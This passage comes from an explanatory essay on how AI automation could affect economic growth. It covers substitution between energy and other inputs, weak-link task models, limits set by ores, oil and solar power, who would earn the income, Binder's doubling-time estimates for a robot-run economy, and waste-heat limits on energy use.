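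Daly distinguished between replacing a resource with existing technology and replacing it by inventing something new. In a 2021 study, John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson measured roughly this difference for energy in the United States. They used decades of data on output, energy use and prices to find the σ that implied a believable pace of technological improvement. From one year to the next, σ between energy and the combination of capital and labour was very close to zero. When energy prices jumped, Americans mostly paid more and used nearly as much energy per unit of output as before.

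Over decades they found much more substitution, which came from invention. Energy-saving technology improved much faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s than before. When it improved faster, technology that saves capital and labour tended to improve more slowly, as one would expect if both relied on the same engineers and research budgets. Substitution of this kind therefore displaces other inventions.

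The short-run estimate is lower than most of the industry-level estimates given earlier, partly because Hassler and his colleagues count improvements in technology separately. It supports Daly's view of what machines can do with existing designs and Stiglitz's view of what research can do. Automated researchers could speed up substitution through research and would also ease the competition for engineers. But it is not clear that the savings of the past 50 years, many of which came from cutting obvious waste, will be as easy to repeat.

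### Weak links among tasks

Recent models of AI and growth contain a similar bottleneck, but the scarce input is usually human labour. In a 2019 model, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat production as a long list of necessary tasks, with σ between tasks below 1. Machines can do some tasks, and only people can do the rest. However productive the machines become, output depends mainly on the tasks that improve slowest, which economists call weak links.

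For example, when σ = 0.5, 1/Y (one divided by total output) is the average of 1/Yᵢ over all tasks, where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks in practically unlimited amounts. For those tasks, 1/Yᵢ falls almost to zero, so the average falls to a tenth of its earlier value and output rises tenfold. The workers who used to do the automated tasks also move to the remaining ones, which now have ten times as many people, and this raises output by another factor of ten. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the general formula, which gives the same hundredfold increase. This increase happens only once, and output then stops growing unless people get better at the remaining tasks or machines take those over too.

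Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. They estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raised overall productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined) by moving one task after another from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, overall productivity would have barely grown by 2023.

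When Jones and Tonetti run the model forward, growth speeds up slowly for at least 75 years. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. The results for the first 75 years are similar whether machines eventually do everything and output explodes, or people keep a few tasks forever and growth eventually slows to the pace at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti warn that the draft's numbers will change, partly because the estimates of how many tasks machines do came from asking ChatGPT. The model is also based on past automation, so it would miss a sudden break with the past, such as AI becoming able to do nearly all tasks within a few years.

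### When the weak link is a material

Full automation removes the human weak links by assumption. If the weak link is copper or land instead, output rises less. In the example above, a factor of ten in the hundredfold increase came from workers moving to the tasks that still needed them. Cheap machines don't free up copper in this way. If a material accounts for 10% of costs and everything else becomes free, output at σ = 0.5 rises at most tenfold, as in the first section, rather than a hundredfold.

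Materials also differ from tasks as bottlenecks because they can't be automated. However much a machine improves at drawing copper wire, it still needs copper. In other ways, materials are easier to deal with. Miners can increase the supply of copper faster than a country can increase its number of workers, at least for a while. Designers can also remove a material from a product altogether, as they did with silver in photography and europium in lamps. Anyone who applies a weak-link model to a material should therefore consider which products need it, as well as its current share of costs.

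### A fixed input among multiplying machines

Trammell and Korinek work out what a fixed input does to growth under full automation, assuming σ = 1. Their economy produces with land, which earns 5% of income, and with machines, which earn the other 95%. In steady growth the stock of machines grows as fast as output. If technology improves by 1% a year, the growth rate g must therefore satisfy

g = 1% + 0.95 × g

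which gives 20% a year. With a constant human workforce and a capital share of 33%, the same improvement in technology gives growth of only 1.5%. Without land in the model, growth would not settle at 20% but would keep accelerating. A small fixed input therefore replaces an explosion with very fast but steady growth, and if technology stopped improving, growth would eventually stop as well.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) emphasizes this last point. Accumulating machines can drive growth forever only if capital's exponent is at least 1. Below that, diminishing returns eventually stop growth. This is correct, but the capital stock can grow enormously first. Suppose investment starts at 30% of the capital stock a year, 10% of the stock wears out each year, the exponent is 0.95 and technology never improves. Growth stops when investment has fallen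 to 10% of the capital stock, and by then the stock has multiplied by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

The value of σ matters far more. If an input in fixed supply starts with a share a of income and σ is below 1, output can never rise by more than a factor of

(1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives this ceiling for a resource that starts with 5% of income.

| σ | Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's |
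|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.7 | about 1,100 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 |
| 1 | no ceiling |

The industry-level estimates of σ for energy given earlier are mostly between 0.2 and 0.7. If they applied to the whole economy and the energy supply never grew, the ceiling on output could be anywhere from twice to a thousand times today's level. That range is so wide that a forecast based on a single σ deserves little confidence. The ceiling would rise in proportion to the energy supply, and it would also rise whenever inventors reduced the energy a product needs.

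Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such limits exist but argue that they are far away. By their figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth is about a thousand times present energy use, and built-up land covers 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. The economy could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold even if resource use had to grow as fast as output. They think land, energy or slow investment is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as 30% a year or more.

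The land figure is generous, since covering all habitable land with buildings would leave no farms or forests, though taller buildings could help. The energy figure is cautious, because Trammell and Korinek's ratio of sunlight to energy use is five times as high. But even if output could grow a great deal before reaching a limit, fast growth may reach it soon. An economy takes 156 years to grow a hundredfold at 3% a year, but less than 18 years at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument gives good reason to think that resources would not prevent an explosion from starting, but much less reason to think that it could last for even one human generation.

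They also calculate that if AI automates research as well as production, growth accelerates as long as the inputs that people can multiply have a combined exponent above about 0.68. Land and resources could then earn almost a third of income without stopping the acceleration. The calculation relies on a measurement of how much extra research has raised American productivity, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects this effect to shrink as research expands. It also assumes σ = 1, so it does not apply if a resource sets a hard ceiling.

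### Who would earn the income

In 2019 Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined the hard case from the first section, in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of a fixed input that is hard to replace. Wage earners do badly in that case, because robots can do their work and also add to demand for the land and energy that make work productive.

Wages need not fall, however. In Trammell and Korinek's version with land, if better technology only makes machines more productive, wages rise as long as σ between machines and workers is below about 20, which is one divided by land's share of income. Wages would fall only if machines were almost perfect substitutes for workers. Full automation might come close to that in a warehouse, but perhaps not in a theatre or a nursery, where customers may care that a human does the work.

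If wages shrink to a small part of income, machine owners and resource owners divide the rest. In the table's scenario, resource owners start with 5% of income, and machines, which by then do all the work, multiply a hundredfold while the supply of resources stays the same. Incomes are shown as multiples of today's total output.

| σ | Total output | Income of resource owners | Income of machine owners |
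|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 14.1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 79.4 | 4.0 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 91.2 | 0.5 | 90.7 |

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the owners of machines to receive nearly all income for a long time. They presume that the share going to natural resources, now about 5%, will eventually approach 100%, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Until then, they think, income will go mainly to the small group of people who own shares in companies. The richest 10% of American households own 93% of publicly traded shares, while property, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half. A modest house in Kansas City would gain little from automation, because its value comes mainly from the building and from being near other people. Cheap land is not yet scarce, and the price of a typical American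 house can buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, and owners cannot move land abroad to avoid it. Robot factories, by contrast, could go almost anywhere once they no longer need local workers, so Trammell and Patel think taxing them would require international agreement. But a tax on resources cannot raise more than the resources earn, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it brought in. They conclude that resource taxes could not hold down inequality while the resource share is around 5%, though they concede that urban land would add to the total.

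The table partly supports them. At σ = 2, a tax that took all resource income would raise revenue equal to half of today's total output. That could pay everyone a basic income, but over 99% of income would still go to the owners of machines. At σ = 0.5, the same tax would raise 14 times today's total output and leave the machine owners with less than a fifth of total income. Taxing land and resources would therefore work best when they limit growth most.

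Poor countries have often caught up by importing machines for their underused workers, but Korinek and Stiglitz expect this route to close when machines no longer need workers. Resource deposits and sunny land could give some countries another way to catch up, as oil already attracts data centres to the Gulf. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today, and at that share the poorest countries would receive no more than this even if they owned all of them. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

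## An economy built and run by robots

The growth models of the previous section lump all machines together. But a steel mill needs excavators, trucks and power stations before anyone can use its steel to build another mill. Statistics on these needs can be used to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concludes that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year. An "industrial explosion" is what would happen if robots built factories that built more robots, so that a shortage of workers no longer held back output. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), works out the details in a series of essays that opens with *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the source of the earlier figures on copper grades and server costs.

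### How fast machines can copy themselves

The calculation combines an input-output table with data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. If all output goes back into production, it has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output, and A is the same table as in the price equation, so Ax is what industries use up. D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment needed per unit of yearly output. An economy growing at rate g must add gBx of new equipment each year. Only one value of g, the maximum growth rate, allows every industry to grow at the same rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute it.

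Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity. A machine in a factory makes one new machine a year and uses one unit of electricity. A machine in a power station produces two units of electricity a year, and 10% of all machines wear out annually. Every two factory machines therefore need one power station machine. These three make two new machines a year, or 0.67 per machine, of which 0.10 per machine replaces those that wear out. The number of machines can therefore grow by at most 57% a year.

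If power stations needed twice as much machinery per unit of electricity, the rate would fall to 0.40. If electricity were free, every machine could work in a factory and the rate would rise to 0.90. It could not rise further, because a machine would still take a year to make another.

These rates are continuous, meaning new machines start producing as soon as they are built. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate, so an economy growing at 0.57 a year doubles in 1.2 years.

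### Doubling in about a year

For the real calculation, Binder used American data for 398 industries in 2017 and replaced all workers with robots and computing. He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000. A robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would save that much in about six weeks. The table shows how the maximum growth rate changes as *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* adds costs one by one, with doubling times in brackets.

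| Costs included so far | Day-and-night operation with normal stops | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Building and delivery delays | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

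An automated economy would probably fall between the two columns. Allowing for depletion and delays, it would double in nine months to 1.2 years, or 1.2 to 2.2 years if people also consumed part of the output. Both columns assume factories run day and night. With today's shifts, doubling would take 1.5 years without consumption and three years with it.

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials tied up in a building site could have been used to expand production elsewhere. The table is based on assumed average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If buildings took two years and equipment arrived immediately, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

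The consumption row rests on a standard economic formula:

growth = (maximum growth rate − ρ) / η

ρ measures how much people prefer having goods now to having them later, and η measures how quickly extra goods lose their value to people as they get richer. The published results correspond to ρ = 10% a year and η = 1.5. The value of η is close to what surveys of economists find, but nobody knows how people would save in such an economy. Countries in an arms race might reinvest nearly everything. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested all its output while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

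Binder says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate. That is hard to reconcile with Part 1, where such an increase lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.46. The economy would still grow extremely fast by historical standards, but it would double in 18 months instead of 11.

### What happens to prices on the way

An economy growing at its maximum rate would mostly make things used to make other things. Construction's share of output would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

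Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to grow this fast immediately. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He expects the prices of many physical goods to rise in the first years, because investors would outbid households for machinery, materials and construction workers.

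Rapid growth would also keep long-lived goods expensive for longer. In this kind of model, the maximum growth rate is also the return on investment. At 0.59 a year, a house that robots could build for $20,000 would have to rent for about $12,000 a year, because the same machines and materials could earn that much by making more machines. The earlier examples of a robot boom used an interest rate of 30%, about half as high.

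### Poorer ores and the end of cheap oil

Poorer metal ores would slow growth very little. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much equipment per tonne, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.780. These mines hold only a tiny part of the economy's equipment, and a growing robot economy would consist largely of steel, which comes from plentiful ore. The table gives Part 1's estimates of how much more equipment mines would need per tonne as the economy grew.

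| Metal | Economy 5 times today's size | 10 times | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.2× | 1.4× | even poor ore is half as rich as the best |
| Copper | 2.0× | 3.3× | falling ore grades |
| Nickel | 2.5× | 4.0× | little of it lies in rich deposits |
| Dysprosium | 4.0× | 7.0× | mines must process other rare earths too |
| Iridium | 4.0× | 7.0× | by-product from very few places |

Together, realistic increases for metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. Iridium is the scarcest metal in the table, with world production of only 7 to 8 tonnes a year. One type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kg of iridium per gigawatt. A year's supply would be enough for less than 20 gigawatts, but another type needs none.

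These estimates show that poorer ore would be affordable, but not that mines could open in time. In the model, anyone who pays for more equipment gets more metal, so it would not have predicted the magnet shortage of 2025, when carmakers had the money but Chinese exporters lacked licences. Its six-month delay for buildings is also far shorter than the 15 to 20 years between finding a copper deposit and mining it. Robots could dig faster, but much of that time goes into exploration and permits.

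Oil is a much bigger problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and companies could recover about 1,500 billion more. Roughly a third of past consumption, about 500 billion barrels, went into building the machines, buildings and roads that exist today. Doubling this capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during construction. Making it five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Oil therefore cannot support much more than a doubling. Part 1 also says that oil would last until the economy was four times its present size, but this estimate seems to include only the 500 billion barrels needed to build each additional capital stock of today's size, and not the other uses.

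Natural gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times as large, and coal for much longer. Burning them would damage the climate long before either ran out, so the practical alternative is to electrify.

### What solar power does to the growth rate

A solar farm needs no fuel, but it needs far more equipment than a gas plant for the same output. In the toy economy, this means power stations need more machines. The table shows the maximum growth rate when one source supplies all the electricity and electricity replaces all fossil fuel, using US government researchers' cost projections for 2030.

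| Energy source | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, no depletion | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Today's mix, oil and gas need 5 times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Solar without batteries | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Solar power with batteries cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and four hours of storage would not last through the night. A real grid would also use wind, nuclear power and long-distance lines, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

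This makes the headline doubling times look optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The rate of 0.70 in the third row of the earlier table is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch to a renewable grid, but the detailed calculation gives 0.45 for solar power with batteries. The same building delays lower that to about 0.40, a doubling time of 1.7 years, and consumption lowers it to about 0.20, a doubling time of three and a half years. Binder now says that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double, which fits the figure without consumption.

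Most industries spend only a few percent of their revenue on energy, but the choice of energy source affects the growth rate more than the price of any metal does. This is because a power station ties up a lot of equipment for each dollar of electricity it sells, and tying up equipment is the largest cost in a fast-growing economy.

### Why old factories might pay again

All these figures assume that robots use the production methods of 2017. American companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, but in a robot economy labour would be cheap and borrowing expensive. Binder estimates that robots and computing could do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. The table compares two hypothetical steel mills, leaving out ore and energy.

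| | Older mill | Modern mill |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment per tonne of yearly output | $500 | $1,000 |
| Work per tonne | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Cost per tonne today (equipment at 10% a year, labour at $30 an hour) | $650 | $160 |
| Cost per tonne with robots (equipment at 80% a year, labour at $2.40 an hour) | $448 | $805 |

The older mill is the better choice in the robot economy because it ties up half as much equipment. American industry has moved the other way since 1947. As manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, the maximum growth rate implied by the country's input-output tables fell by more than half.

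To see how much older methods could help, Binder had a computer choose the cheapest method for each of 97 goods from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. The other industries were too different to compare across decades. He also removed offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need, replaced durable equipment with cheaper, short-lived versions, and assumed AI would manage ordinary factories more like the best ones. With all these changes, his central estimate of the maximum growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

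Some of these gains are much more certain than others. Robots clearly need no offices, and removing what serves only human staff gives 0.88 a year even with some building delays. It is harder to know how flimsy a factory can be and still work, and those estimates came from an AI model. Older methods may also use more energy, as aluminium smelters did in the 1940s. The calculation includes the cost of that energy, but Binder did not recalculate how quickly the older methods would deplete resources.

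### A power station that lasts a year

Faster growth than this would require new technology, most obviously in energy. A power source's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. If the payback time is one year, energy production cannot grow at a rate above 1.0 a year, even if nothing else limits it. Engineers estimate a payback time of about a year for today's large solar farms, while Binder's input-output tables give 1.6 years.

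Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year could be a better investment. Binder therefore designed a plastic film, about a tenth of a millimetre thick, with two layers of perovskite, a crystal that turns light into electricity. Machines would roll the film out over the ground and staple it down. One square metre would take about 4 megajoules to make and produce 40 watts on average, so it would generate the energy used to make it in little more than a day.

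The rest of the system takes longer to pay back. With iron-based batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time is about ten days, and nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into cables, converters and pylons. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would be about three days. Once the energy needed to build the factories and the time lost in construction are included, the energy system could double in roughly 16 days, or about a month with factories as heavy as today's.

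Nobody has built such a system. Manufacturers do not yet produce this kind of perovskite cell on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has worked for only hundreds of hours but would have to last a year. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped design the system and estimated how much material the factories would need. Raw materials would also become a problem fairly soon, because building 100 terawatts of the system, five times present energy use, would take more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Seawater could supply the iodine, and a different cell might avoid caesium.

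Even a perfect power source would not make the whole economy double in days, because the economy would still have to make machine tools and steel. Without equipment that serves only human workers, an economy running on today's fuels could grow at a maximum rate of 1.15 a year. The maximum would be 0.48 with today's solar panels and about 1.5 if energy were completely free. Better energy technology could therefore make a solar-powered economy grow about three times as fast, but other industries would then limit its growth.

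### A simpler route to the same answer

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar doubling time with much less data. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with equipment and buildings worth $5.4 trillion. If all that value went into new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could make growth two to four times faster, so they estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

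Davidson and Hadshar also consider a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But factories for millions of robots would cost more than renting space in existing ones, and building the factories within weeks would be very expensive. For these reasons they raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace engineers and managers. The estimate is rough, since elsewhere they expect the first doublings to take "a few years".

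The agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates compare output with equipment, an approach Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting. Their estimate is also much cruder than his, since it treats manufacturing as if it could build its own mines and power stations.

Davidson and Hadshar deal with natural resources in a footnote. They argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used resources more efficiently, found substitutes or improved mining. They add that the human body consists of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so in principle a capable robot needs no rare materials.

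The historical argument is a good reason to distrust predictions of imminent exhaustion, but it draws on economies that grew by a few percent a year and often had decades to adjust. Car factories stopped within weeks in 2025 although motors without rare earths already existed. A robot economy could likewise run into many temporary shortages, even if none was permanent. The comparison with the human body shows what physics allows, but nobody knows how to build a robot that way. Davidson and Hadshar call resource limits an important subject for further research and consider energy a firmer limit than materials.

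### Averages that hide bottlenecks

Binder's tables cover purchases for all 398 industries but equipment for only about 70 broader groups, so each industry is given its group's average. Equipment per unit of output largely determines the growth rate, so this lack of detail is a weakness. Using only 45 industries lowers the American rate from 0.61 to 0.54, which suggests that more detail would raise the estimate rather than lower it. Most other rich countries fall between 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France.

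Averages are more misleading for specialised equipment. The tables record what a chip factory pays for a lithography machine, but not that a single company, ASML, makes all the best ones. In a steadily growing economy, ASML would grow along with everything else. In the first few years, it could easily delay the rest of the economy, though robots might manage with older kinds of chips.

Assuming fixed methods causes errors in both directions. It leaves out new technology and substitution, which would speed up growth. It also means treating robots as if they would match the output of experienced staff from the first day, and factories as if they could run day and night without buying more materials per unit. If machines wore out in proportion to their use, the rate with no stops would be about 0.09 lower.

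A few tasks that only people can do would not prevent the first doublings. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow about 20-fold before labour ran short. Binder expects AI to have taken over the remaining task by then. The argument resembles the weak-link models of the previous section, and it holds only if the freed workers can learn the task.

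### Who would want so much, and who would allow it

Companies build factories because they expect to sell what the factories make. An economy that doubled every year would soon produce more than people could use, unless its owners wanted output for its own sake. But Binder argues that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output. That is a little more than three doublings, which would take about four to seven years if each took 1.2 to 2.2 years. A lack of demand therefore seems unlikely to stop explosive growth at the start, provided that poor people have money to spend. It could well slow growth within a decade, except where governments wanted weapons or investors wanted ever more computing.

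Regulation is harder to predict. Binder argues that no country could restrict robots for long, because a rival that allowed them would become far richer and stronger. Data centres fit this pattern so far. New York's moratorium froze the project at Massena, while Kentucky is getting a data centre at Hawesville. But many countries have limited nuclear power and genetically modified crops for decades, even though their neighbours profited from them. These precedents do not settle the matter, because both the gains from robots and the fears about them would be much larger.

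The most basic objection to the calculation is that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), made this point about Binder's work, and it is correct. A maximum growth rate describes what equipment could do if machines did all the work and owners reinvested nearly everything. Binder largely accepts the first condition, since he writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Even with full automation, people would still have to choose to build at that speed.

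The calculation does refute the claim that physical production is too slow to double within a year or two. Growth would fall to an ordinary 3% a year only if resources became far more expensive than any of these estimates suggest. Even if oil, gas and all mining needed 20 times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would still be 0.17 a year, with a doubling time of about four years.

### Waste heat

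Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (TW), and the sunlight the Earth absorbs at about 120,000 TW. This heat therefore hardly affects the Earth's temperature today, but it would if energy use doubled enough times.

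| Doublings | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Direct warming if all of it is new heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 640 TW | 0.5% | 0.3°C |
| 7 | 2,600 TW | 2% | 1.3°C |
| 10 | 20,500 TW | 17% | 10°C |

The last column uses the law that a warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. It leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, which would probably at least double the warming. After seven doublings, the heat would already exceed the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

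World energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964. Ten doublings would take over 300 years at that rate, but only 12 to 22 years at one doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years. Better efficiency would delay the energy limit only briefly, since halving the energy needed per unit of output allows only one more doubling of output.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water after 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which they apply to all the world's energy use, although AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. Energy use in a robot economy would grow faster than 15% a year. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before the oceans boiled.

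This limit applies to fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise stay stored in matter. Cheap fusion would not remove it. Solar, wind and hydroelectric power mostly use energy that would have become heat on Earth anyway. Solar panels can still cause some warming because they are darker than the ground beneath them. On bright desert sand, the extra sunlight they absorb could contain about as much energy as the electricity they produce.

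*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that energy use growing by about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from the planet or its star. But after about 900 years of 1% growth, energy use on Earth would equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Any further solar energy would have to come from collectors in space, and it would add new heat too.

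A solar-powered robot economy would run short of land before it overheated the planet. Panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW if they produced 40 watts per square metre, the output of Binder's film in a sunny place. That is enough for just over eight doublings. At the output of a typical solar farm today, they would supply about 1,700 TW, enough for a little over six. Davidson and Hadshar imagine 100 trillion robots running on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even with Binder's film, their panels would cover half the planet's surface, which is more than all its land. Using a tenth of the land would leave room for farms and forests and allow about five doublings, which would take 8 to 17 years at 1.7 to 3.5 years each.
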